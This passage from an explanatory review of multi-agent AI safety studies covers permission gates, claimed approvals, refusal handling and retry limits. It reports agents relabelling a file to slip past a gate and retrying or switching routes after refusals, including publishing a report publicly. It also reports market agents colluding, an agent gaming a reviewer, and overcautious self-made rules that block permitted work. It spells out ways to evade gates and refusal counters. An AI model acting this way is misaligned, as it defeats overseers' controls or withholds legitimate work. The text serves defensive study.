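A message can also contain just a claim that someone has approved the work. In *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such a claim when the tasks were harmful. One model planned each task and another responded to the plan, without access to real tools. In some runs, the second model's instructions stated that the planner had validated and approved the task.

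The claim raised compliance by 16 percentage points for DeepSeek's model and 11 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It made little difference for GPT-4o mini (2 points) and lowered compliance by 17 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. None of these four results is statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. When the planner and executor ran on the same model, the claim raised compliance by 18 to 23 points for every model except Claude, and those three increases were significant after correction. An organization that runs all its agents on one model may therefore have more reason to worry about claimed approvals.

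Liu and colleagues also replaced the claim with an instruction to evaluate the task independently. Compliance fell from 60% for both models to 13% for GPT-4o mini and 23% for DeepSeek. When they only removed the claim, compliance rose to 70% for GPT-4o mini but fell to 47% for DeepSeek.

These percentages are rough because a language model judged compliance, and it found compliance more often than two other models did on a sample of the same answers. The comparison also covered only harmful tasks, so it doesn't show how much legitimate work a more sceptical executor would refuse. Still, the sentence telling an executor that somebody has already checked its task is easy to change and seems to have little benefit.

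### Six rule systems for one restricted file

*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, August 2026) tested whether agents respect a permission when breaking it would be convenient. It is the first paper from POLIS, a research programme on rules for systems of agents.

The main experiment has three roles: a planner and a specialist at an organisation called Alpha, and a specialist at another organisation, Beta. The planner holds a restricted file and can give the work to either specialist. The file may go to Beta only if someone approves the transfer or, in some scenarios, if the planner first removes the sensitive content in an authorised way. The planner chooses up to six actions, and a program determines what each one does. If a gate blocks an action, the planner can try another.

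Sending the file to Beta earned 10 points, or 9 with approval. Using the internal option earned 10, 8, 5 or 2 points, depending on how strongly Abdullah X wanted to tempt the planner. The experiment combined these four reward levels with six fields, such as law and finance, and four kinds of scenario, for a total of 96 cases. Four models played each case under each rule system, giving 384 episodes per system.

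The file has an original permission, which only an approval or authorised cleaning can change, and a visible permission, which some parts of the system consult. The two normally agree, but in one kind of scenario an ordinary change, such as relabelling the file, can change the visible permission to "allowed" even though nobody has lifted the original restriction.

| Rule system | Episodes with a violation | Tasks completed without one |
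|---|---|---|
| No rule | 46 | 332 |
| Brief prompt | 27 | 349 |
| Detailed prompt | 0 | 365 |
| Detailed prompt with the original permission | 7 | 359 |
| Gate that reads the visible permission | 22 | 358 |
| Gate that reads the original permission | 0 | 367 |

In the first row, the planner had no instruction against sending the file to Beta, so the 46 violations show how attractive that route was rather than how often planners disobeyed. The violation rate rose from 0% when the internal option was worth 10 points to 20.8% when it was worth 2.

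The fourth row is odd because planners that received the original permission along with detailed rules broke the rule seven times, while planners with the detailed prompt alone never did. Abdullah X doesn't explain this. The difference may be due to wording, which would be a reason not to rely too heavily on the zero in the row above.

### Two different zeros

No violations occurred with either the detailed prompt or the gate that read the original permission. Planners given the prompt never attempted one. With the gate, planners attempted violations in 51 of the 384 episodes, and the gate blocked every attempt.

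The gate achieved this without preventing much work. After a refusal, the planner still completed the task safely in 44 of the 51 episodes, which gave this system the most safe completions of the six.

The prompt and the gate fail in different ways. If a new model follows the prompt less closely, nothing else keeps the file from Beta. If somebody corrupts the record of original permissions, the gate will enforce the wrong permissions. A separate test gives some idea of the first risk. Abdullah X phrased the same tasks in three ways and found violations in 1.7% of episodes with the detailed prompt (about 5 of 288) and in none with the gate. Even in the main experiment, zero violations in 384 episodes are compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%.

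The prompt also seems to have made planners more cautious than necessary. Its instructions were to use an internal route whenever one was available, even when asking for approval would have scored higher. The planners' average score was 6.24, almost exactly the 6.25 they would get by completing every task internally. With the gate, the average was 6.78. These scores include small deductions that Abdullah X chose for approvals and refusals, so the exact gap means little, but the prompt probably did lower scores in getting to zero.

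### Changing the label instead of getting permission

The other gate let the file through in 22 of 96 relabelling episodes, which accounted for all its violations. The gate that read the original permission let it through in 0 of 96. In a typical case, the planner recognised that the current permission blocked the better-paid route. Without being told to look for a loophole, it relabelled the file, which changed the visible permission to "allowed", and then sent the file to Beta.

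In 8 of the 22 episodes, the gate had refused a planner before the violation. In the other 14, it never blocked anything, so a log of refusals would have given no warning.

Abdullah X built the loophole into the gate and designed the other gate to be immune to it. The experiment measures whether planners would use the loophole, which depended heavily on the model. DeepSeek V3.2 used it in 18 of 24 episodes and Mistral Small 4 in 4 of 24, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 Mini never did. More capable models were not necessarily safer. In a smaller set of especially tempting cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke the rule in a quarter of its episodes with the gate that had the loophole.

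The table doesn't show that a good prompt beats a poor gate, because the two groups of planners had different information. Planners given the detailed prompt were told outright that relabelling a file doesn't remove its restriction. Planners facing the poor gate weren't told this, but they did learn that the gate would check the visible permission. No rule system combined the detailed prompt with a gate, although a real organisation could easily use both.

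Telling agents what a gate checks can change their behaviour. In another POLIS experiment, four agents requested shares of a computer's capacity, and a program capped each request at 30 units. When agents that needed less than 30 couldn't see the cap, 2 of their 512 requests were for exactly 30. When they could see it, the number rose to 23. It fell to zero when an added sentence told them to request only what they needed. The effect is small, but it suggests that a shop that tells its agents about a €50 limit on unreviewed refunds should watch for refunds of exactly €50.

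The most important limit of the file experiment is that one planner made every routing choice. The episode ended once the planner gave the file to a specialist, so the specialist never acted. The experiment therefore tests whether one agent respects a permission as the file it holds changes, but not whether the permission stays intact when several agents each interpret it and pass it on.

### Why did a written rule fail in a market?

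Another experiment seems to contradict the prompt's success. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents run competing firms in a simulated market. Each round, both firms chose how much of each of two products to make, and prices fell as total output rose. The firms could earn more by colluding, for example by each leaving one product to the other.

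The researchers compared three arrangements, each with 90 runs across six combinations of models. The first had no rules against collusion. In the second, the agents received a written constitution that prohibited it. In the third, a program monitored the market and enforced the rules with warnings, fines and temporary suspension.

| Arrangement | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|
| No rules | 50.0% |
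| Written constitution | 44.4% |
| Enforced rules | 5.6% |

The enforcement worked mainly through penalties, not as a gate. The program didn't rewrite the firms' decisions, though it did force a suspended firm's production to zero, which happened 12 times in the 90 runs. Usually it made collusion less profitable, with fines that started at 35% of a round's profit and rose to 100%. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give the condition for this to work as

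*pS* ≥ Δπ

Here Δπ is the extra profit from colluding, *p* is the chance that the evidence triggers a penalty, and *S* is the expected loss if it does. If colluding earns an extra $200 and the chance of a penalty is 40%, the penalty has to cost at least $500.

In POLIS, no planner with the detailed prompt broke the rule, even at the highest level of temptation, where the forbidden route earned 10 points and the internal one earned 2. This doesn't fit very well with one explanation for the different results, which is that obeying meant giving up more in the market.

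A better explanation lies in the rules themselves. Sending a restricted file to Beta is a single recognisable act, and the POLIS prompt listed what to do instead. Collusion in the market was a pattern over many rounds. An honest competitor also makes more of the product that is cheaper for it to produce, and the constitution didn't define how much specialisation was too much. It also instructed each firm to maximise its own profit, which is the motive for collusion. An agent could easily have read its instructions as permission for what it was doing.

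The enforced rules came with clearer guidance. In every round, each firm learned whether it was under review or paying a fine, and any firm in trouble was advised to spread its production over both products. No arrangement gave the firms these notices without the fines, so some of the improvement may have come from the information rather than the fines.

The researchers also judged collusion largely by how much each firm specialised and how far one firm dominated each product. The monitoring program penalised firms on the same two measures, so the agents may partly have learned to look competitive on them, a risk that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge.

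The two experiments also used different models, so they can't settle whether written rules work. But they give a reason to expect that a prompt will work better if it forbids a specific act and names the alternative ("Never refund an item the customer hasn't reported broken; ask which item broke") than if it prohibits a general kind of behaviour ("Don't be too generous with refunds").

### Permissions that depend on earlier steps

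A gate can approve every action correctly and still miss a violation that depends on the order of the actions. For example, a shop may allow an agent to read the customer list and to email suppliers. An email is riskier after the agent has read the list, because it could contain customer data, but a gate that checks only the email can't detect whether the agent read the list first.

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose rules that take the whole path into account. Each rule calculates the probability of a violation from four inputs:

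π(*A*, *P*, *s*\*, Σ)

*A* is the agent, *P* is the list of steps it has taken, *s*\* is the step it proposes, and Σ is a record shared by all the organisation's agents. Ordinary access control uses only the agent and the type of action. The shared record matters when no single agent's history contains the whole violation. For example, a bank may have to keep information about pending deals away from its traders. If an advisory agent reads about a deal and then passes work to a trading agent, only a record covering both agents shows the violation.

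The gate doesn't have to reread the full history each time. It can keep a few facts up to date, such as the most sensitive data the agent has touched and whether anyone has approved anything. It then combines the rules' results into the chance that the step breaks at least one of them:

1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

This formula can make a gate very strict without anybody intending it. If ten rules each assign a 5% chance of a violation, the combined figure is 40%. That is reasonable if the ten risks are independent, but far too high if all ten rules are triggered by the same feature of the action.

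One of the example rules has a more serious weakness. It blocks an external action by a high-risk agent unless the agent's history contains a human approval, but as written, any approval is enough. Once a clerk had approved the toaster refund, the agent could email the customer list to a supplier. The rule would need to require an approval of the same action, object and recipient.

Handoffs also complicate path rules because a subagent has its own history. If the shop's planner asks a subagent to summarise complaints, the planner's history may show only that it received a summary, even if the summary contains customers' addresses. Kaptein and colleagues argue that the planner should at least inherit the highest sensitivity level of the data the subagent handled and any information barriers it triggered. They leave open what else should pass back and whether a subagent's violations should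 count against the agent that started it.

Their paper presents no experiments, and its example system comes from Kyvvu, a company where two of the authors work. The idea is still plausible. Hossain and colleagues tested a similar rule in a monitor that traced where each file's contents came from, and the monitor stopped most of the forbidden actions.

### Checking the pieces together

Agents can also assemble something forbidden from harmless parts. Suppose one agent passes on "12" and another "34", and a third joins them into the access code 1234. A gate that scans each message for the complete code will not detect this.

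Zhang and colleagues tested this by spreading parts of protected records over several messages or agents. They kept the proposed action and the policy the same and changed only what the reviewer could see:

| What the reviewer checked | Forbidden uses that went ahead | Permitted uses that went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Each piece separately | 413 of 480 | 459 of 480 |
| All the pieces together | 0 of 480 | 459 of 480 |

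The researchers made sure beforehand that no single piece would reveal the record, so the 413 doesn't show how common the problem is. In a more natural version, models wrote their own messages from the pieces they received. The messages combined into a forbidden record in only 3 of 60 cases, and the same model combined them each time. The gate stopped all three, but the models also supplied the permitted record in only 15 of the 60 cases.

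In 19 of 168 cases where as many as 15 agents each held part of a record, the reviewer had all the pieces but couldn't work out which record they belonged to. The system then let the proposed action through because it had found no protected record. Refusing every unclear case would have prevented this but also stopped permitted uses.

### Scoring refusals and permitted work together

A gate that refuses everything has no realised violations. To keep such a gate from looking good, Zhang and colleagues put a forbidden use and a permitted one in the same scenario and score them together:

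*C* = (1 − *D*) × *A*

*D* is 1 if the forbidden use goes ahead and 0 otherwise. *A* is 1 if the permitted use succeeds and 0 otherwise. A gate that refuses everything or allows everything scores 0. The shop could pair a refund for the toaster with a refund for the kettle on the same order, and give the gate a point only if it allows the first and blocks the second.

A reviewer that looked for sensitive types of content, such as access codes, usually withheld the forbidden value, but it never scored a point because it didn't supply the permitted value of the same type. When the reviewer knew which value was which, and code enforced the decision, the average score rose to about 99%. In 2,304 runs of that final version, no exact copy of a forbidden value got out, though the measure doesn't count paraphrased or disguised copies.

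Zhang and colleagues also tested how well agents themselves pass on information about permissions. With precise instructions, the agents kept an almost complete record of where each piece of information had come from. They were much worse at accurately passing on an unverified claim that something was allowed. In 676 of 840 runs, at least one agent changed what the claim permitted or how much authority it had, so an unverified claim could become an approval as it passed between agents.

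The remedy was to handle this outside the agents. Software recorded the origin of each piece, a separate model compared the proposed action with the trusted policy, and a gate checked the result again before anything took effect. Zhang and colleagues tried four models for the comparison step, and each chose correctly in all 480 of its cases. In another test, unverified claims of permission had little effect on which actions went ahead, as long as the gate followed the trusted policy.

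An approval can also expire because the policy changes. When that happened, a gate that gave the agents one repair attempt stopped the outdated action, but the agents didn't produce the action that the new policy allowed until they reread the current policy.

A final test used office tasks, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 running the agents. One agent passed on a forbidden action along with the legitimate task, and another had instructions to attempt both. The forbidden action went ahead in 21 of 24 cases without a gate and in none with a gate. The number of tasks with an acceptable overall result rose from 9 to 21 with the gate. In one example, the agents added a lunch to the calendar with or without the gate, but without it they also forwarded a private email.

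The agents made the exact tool call the task required in 5 of 24 cases both with and without the gate, so it did not improve their legitimate work. Four cases still ended in a security violation with the gate, because it covered only the specific, known forbidden action. The setup was also artificial, since earlier versions of the attack had never got Sonnet to carry out the forbidden action.

The clerk's approval of the refund should be a record that the agents can read but not edit. It should name the toaster, the €40, the customer's card, the executor and the policy version. The payment tool should compare its final call with that record and look up the current policy just before the money moves. If the executor wants to pay into a different account, it needs a new approval, even if other agents have told it that the clerk won't object.

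## What happens after a gate refuses an action?

Suppose the executor tries to send the €40 refund to a bank account from a later email, and the payment tool refuses because the clerk approved the customer's card. The executor still has an instruction to pay, and the customer is still waiting. The software around the gate can respond in several ways:

- Stop the task.
- Give the executor the reason and let it try again.
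- Let it look for another route, such as store credit. Most refused planners in the POLIS file experiment found a safe one.
- Return to an earlier point and repeat the work, as StateGate does when files are missing.
- Ask a person.

When an action fails, the agent may try another route, which can be worse. After an upload to an internal drive failed at Anthropic, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do. The new route therefore needs a gate too. In the shop's earlier figures, store credit went through a tool that nobody had connected to the gate, so an executor whose action was refused could have issued store credit without review.

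In some configurations, a refusal has almost no effect. *AC4A* (2026) describes a permission system in which the agent can ask the user for a permission it lacks. In another mode, called YOLO, a language model identifies and grants the missing permission, and the agent retries until the action succeeds.

### The arithmetic of repeated tries

Auto mode's classifier missed 17% of overreaching actions in Anthropic's test. If each try passes independently with probability 0.17, the chance that at least one of three passes is

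1 − 0.83³ = 43%

The confidence interval around the 17% gives anything from 25% to 66% for three tries.

An agent may also drop a bad action after a refusal. The table shows how many bad actions would eventually take effect at the same 17% miss rate.

| What follows a refusal | Agent tries again half the time | Agent always tries again |
|---|---|---|
| The task stops | 17% | 17% |
| Up to three reviewed tries, then the task stops | 27% | 43% |
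| Up to three reviewed tries, then a person decides | 39% | 92% |
| Two reviewed tries, then one unreviewed | 41% | 100% |

The third row assumes that the person approves 86% of bad actions, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands. Those testers didn't know of any earlier refusals. Someone who learns that a classifier has just refused an action three times may check it much more carefully, but none of the studies covered so far measured this.

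Real tries aren't independent. If an agent repeats the same call to a fixed-code gate and the records haven't changed, it gets the same refusal every time. A classifier may also make the same mistakes consistently. If it always misses the same 17% of bad actions and catches the rest, three tries at the same action are no more dangerous than one. But an agent that learns from each refusal can improve its chances. If they rise from 17% to 30% and then 50%, the chance that at least one of three tries passes is 71%.

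A gate that judges each try afresh also ignores the evidence from earlier refusals. Suppose the classifier reviews the shop's 1,000 refunds, of which 50 are bad, and refuses about 42 of the bad ones and 24 (2.5%) of the good ones. If the agents resubmit all the refused refunds unchanged and the classifier's errors are independent between tries, about 7 bad and 23 good refunds pass on the second try. Roughly 23% of these second-try approvals are bad, compared with 0.9% of first-try approvals. The shop's threshold for refusing a refund was a 20% chance of harm, so the shop should still refuse an unchanged refund that passes on the second try. A gate can apply this reasoning only if it records earlier refusals.

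### A check that ends after two refusals

JevAct, the checking system from *Think Before You Act*, shows both the benefit of letting agents revise and the risk of giving way to them. Claude Opus 4.6 writes JevAct's code checks and yes/no questions from the company's policy before any conversation starts. A separate decision model, Kev, answers the questions with probabilities instead of text, and JevAct counts an answer as "no" only if the probability of "yes" is 5% or less.

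If the gate refuses a change to a record, the agent can revise the change up to twice. If the agent tries to end the task too early, it gets a list of steps it hasn't tried and one chance to revise.

The experiments compared the same agents with and without JevAct, running each task three times.

| Benchmark | What the agents do | Agents that succeeded more often in all three runs | Average change in points |
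|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom | Help customers fix phone problems | 8 of 8 | +16.9 |
| Airline | Book, change and cancel flights | 4 of 6 | +3.0 |
| BFCL | Call software functions, with no written policy | 9 of 9 | +3.2 |

On Telecom, the share of tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 completed in all three runs rose from 39.5% to 80.7%. Agents there often fail by giving up too soon, so refusing to let them probably explains much of the gain, although the experiment didn't test that check separately. The other two Airline agents did slightly worse with JevAct.

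The Telecom gain may be fragile. GPT-4.1 played the customers in the main experiment, but when gpt-oss-120b took that role, success in all three runs changed by −1.8 points (95% interval −7.9 to +4.4).

Some agents may also benefit from any second look. In a further Airline test, asking GPT-4.1 to recheck every change to a record barely altered the share of tasks it completed in all three runs (26% to 28%), while the full check raised it to 40%. For gpt-oss-120b, the recheck alone raised that share from 32% to 42%, as much as the full check did. The content of the refusal therefore mattered for GPT-4.1, but gpt-oss-120b seems to have benefited mainly from another try.

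After the second refusal, JevAct tells the agent to reply to the customer instead of calling the tool again, but the software doesn't enforce this. Once the agent has used its revisions, its next draft goes through unchecked. JevAct can therefore help a cooperative agent correct mistakes, but it isn't strictly a gate. The published results count completed tasks, so they don't show how often a forbidden call got through unchecked.

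The exception keeps a wrong refusal from blocking the agent forever, but wrong refusals seem to be rare. In an offline test on Airline calls, the gate refused only 2 of 159 correct calls based on Kev's answers, and in another test the code checks flagged 1.4% of correct calls. A shop could send the third draft to a clerk instead of running it, and few good refunds would reach the clerk.

Closing this loophole would still leave many mistakes. Kev's answers caught only 32 of 101 incorrect calls in the offline test. Forty-two of the 101 broke none of the rules the questions check, because the questions cover the company's policy rather than what the customer wanted. A refund for the kettle could satisfy every rule even though it was the toaster that broke.

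### Limits on refusals

Coding agents use limits that don't allow an unchecked action when they are reached. Anthropic gives Claude the classifier's reason for the block and instructs it to find a safer path and not to work around the block. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar arrangement for Codex.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals in a row | 3 | 3 |
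| Refusals overall | 20 in a session | 10 in the last 50 reviews of a turn |
| What follows | The user takes over approvals; an unattended run ends | The turn ends |

The limit on consecutive refusals quickly stops an agent that keeps repeating forbidden attempts, but in Codex any review that doesn't end in a refusal resets the count. An agent could alternate forbidden attempts with harmless steps and never reach the limit of three. The overall limit addresses this, but it still allows many attempts. If each attempt independently had a 17% chance of passing, at least one of 20 would pass 98% of the time. Codex's overall limit also covers only the most recent 50 reviews, so an agent that stays below ten refusals in any 50 can continue until the turn ends.

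These limits would rarely interrupt ordinary users. At auto mode's false-block rate of 0.4%, an agent would have 20 safe actions wrongly refused only after about 5,000 had been reviewed. The limits would interrupt unclear tasks more often. In Ji and colleagues' test of ambiguous requests, the classifier blocked 31.9% of the acceptable actions it checked. If those errors were independent, three acceptable actions in a row would all be blocked about 3% of the time.

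The shop could set a much tighter limit by counting refusals for each order. After two refusals on a toaster order, a clerk would take over and see all the rejected drafts. The count should stay with the order when the work passes to another agent, because otherwise every handoff would give the agents new tries.

### When the gate gives no answer

A gate can also fail to produce a verdict, perhaps because its model is unavailable or a record is missing. The action then proceeds if the gate fails open and stops if it fails closed.

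JevAct's code checks fail open, since an error in the code counts as "no violation". According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, Claude Code's auto mode fails closed, denying an action when Anthropic's servers are meant to review it but return no verdict or an unreadable one. *KAIJU* (2026) also denies an action when its gate can't reach an outside approval service.

Whether a gate should fail open or closed depends on which costs less on average. Paying an unreviewed refund costs the shop an average of 0.05 × €80 = €4, while refusing it costs 0.95 × €20 = €19, so failing open is cheaper. For the database without a backup, allowing an unreviewed deletion costs €50 on average and refusing it costs about €20, so the gate should fail closed.

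The shop can also hold a refund until the gate works again. Each hour of delay costs €0.40, so holding the refund is cheaper than paying it without review if the outage lasts less than ten hours. The case for holding is stronger if somebody can cause the outage, for example by flooding the gate with requests, because more than 5% of the refunds may then be bad.

Failing closed takes careful coding. Suppose a rule allows a refund only if the order has no earlier refund. If the refund record doesn't load, a carelessly written program finds no earlier refund and pays again. The gate in *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) treats missing information as an error instead of a "no", and refuses. It also counts a single-use action as used once the tool call starts, so if the result never arrives, the agent can't repeat a refund that may already have gone through.

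The agent should know whether the gate refused its action or failed to reach a decision. Codex reports timeouts separately from refusals, with a message that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. Without that information, an executor making a payment might look for another way to pay when it only needed to wait.

A gate that fails closed can also make an agent useless if nobody is available to approve its actions. Sankar and colleagues tested this with agents that were allowed to read records but not change them. Direct attacks through malicious instructions succeeded in 5.9% of cases, down from 57.9% without the gate, but success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecom, where few legitimate tasks required changing a record, the success rate on those tasks stayed at about 75%.

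### Should the agent learn the reason?

In another experiment, Sankar and colleagues compared a bare refusal with one that named the broken rule and gave a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm. Five Qwen models each handled 278 customer-service tasks.

| | No gate | Bare refusal | Refusal with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls blocked | – | 983 | 719 |
| Refused actions later carried out properly | – | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
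| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

Agents often repeated the same call when the gate refused it without giving a reason. When the gate explained the refusal, they more often supplied what was missing and then succeeded. Most refused actions never went ahead, which was the right outcome for many of them. Task completion was two points higher when the gate gave a reason than when it only refused, but that difference could be due to chance.

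A program can sometimes supply the correction itself. Sankar and colleagues replayed 252 refusals caused by a wrong value in the call, and a search program found an acceptable change for 88 of them. Of these changes, 64 sent a refund to the original payment method, as the shop's executor should have done. The agents never received the corrections, so the effect on completed tasks is unknown.

*KAIJU* takes the opposite approach and returns only a general error, so the agent learns that a step failed but not why. An agent that knows why a gate blocked a command can rephrase the command, try another tool or probe the limits of the rule. Withholding the reason also makes an honest mistake harder to correct.

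Whether it is safe to explain a refusal depends on what the gate checks. If the rule requires the customer's confirmation and the gate checks for it in a record the agent can't edit, the agent can pass only by getting the confirmation, so explaining the rule just tells the agent what is allowed. If the gate blocks only commands that contain the text `rm`, explaining this shows the agent that it can delete the file with Python instead. Similarly, when a POLIS gate relied on a label that planners could change, some planners changed it after being refused and sent the file anyway.

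Sankar and colleagues' results are somewhat reassuring about gates that check trusted facts. A model checked runs against the full written policy, including parts the gate didn't cover, and flagged violations in 6.5% of runs with explained refusals and 5.6% of runs with bare ones. That difference could easily be due to chance, and the model also made mistakes.

OpenAI says that in internal use, Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of refusals. OpenAI also monitors Codex for attempts to game the reviewer and stops it after repeated refusals, partly to make such attempts less likely.

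Some models hardly respond to a refusal. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) gave agents unanswerable questions and a search tool that could refuse with an explanation instead of returning irrelevant passages. The refusals raised the average rate of giving no answer from 24.4% to 83.7% for three models, including Claude Haiku 4.5. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the rate rose only from 1.4% to 3.2%, though an instruction in the prompt raised it to 17.3%. The tool could not block an answer, so these results show how models treat a refusal they can ignore.

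### Learning a rule from past refusals

Refusals could also lead an agent to propose fewer bad actions in later tasks. *Governed Individuation* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three small models that chose actions in invented scenarios, mostly involving a robot. Each model wrote one general rule from a record of earlier refusals, then used it on new tasks with forbidden actions whose names it hadn't seen.

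The researchers also had the models write rules from shuffled records, which paired the same refused actions with the wrong reasons, and from refusals of a different kind.

| Forbidden proposals | No rule | Rule from refusals | Rule from shuffled refusals | Rule from other kinds of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 34% | 0% | 0% | 14% |
| Qwen | 43% | 26% | 22% | 29% |
| Phi | 55% | 43% | 28% | 43% |

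All three models proposed fewer forbidden actions with a rule derived from their own refused actions, but with only seven new tasks per model, none of the reductions is statistically significant. The shuffled records worked as well or better, so the models apparently learned to avoid certain kinds of action without learning why the gate had refused them.

Mistral wrote itself a sensible but broad rule to avoid anything that needs human authorisation, uses destructive force or puts people at risk. In a later test that included permitted actions resembling forbidden ones, the rule cut Mistral's violations from 86% to 11%, but Mistral also avoided 26% of the permitted actions. With a simple instruction to be cautious, it avoided none of them.

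Telling a model which actions the gate refused may still help. Qwen proposed forbidden actions 5.4% of the time with this feedback, 22.9% when told only that there had been a refusal, and 35.7% with no feedback. The difference between the first two rates falls just short of statistical significance, and Mistral showed no clear difference.

Such a test may be too easy for larger models to learn anything from it. Even without a record of refusals, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash chose no forbidden actions and didn't avoid any permitted ones, so their results don't show whether refusals would help them with harder cases.

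Qin and colleagues keep the learned rule separate from the gate. The rule can change what the agent proposes, but only an operator can widen what the gate allows. A bad rule may therefore make the agent overcautious but can't give it more authority.

Fewer refusals could mean that the shop's agents understand the policy better, or that they have learned which bad refunds get through the gate. The shop can find out by having a clerk check a sample of the refunds that passed. If refusals fall while the share of bad refunds in that sample rises, the agents are learning how to get bad refunds through.
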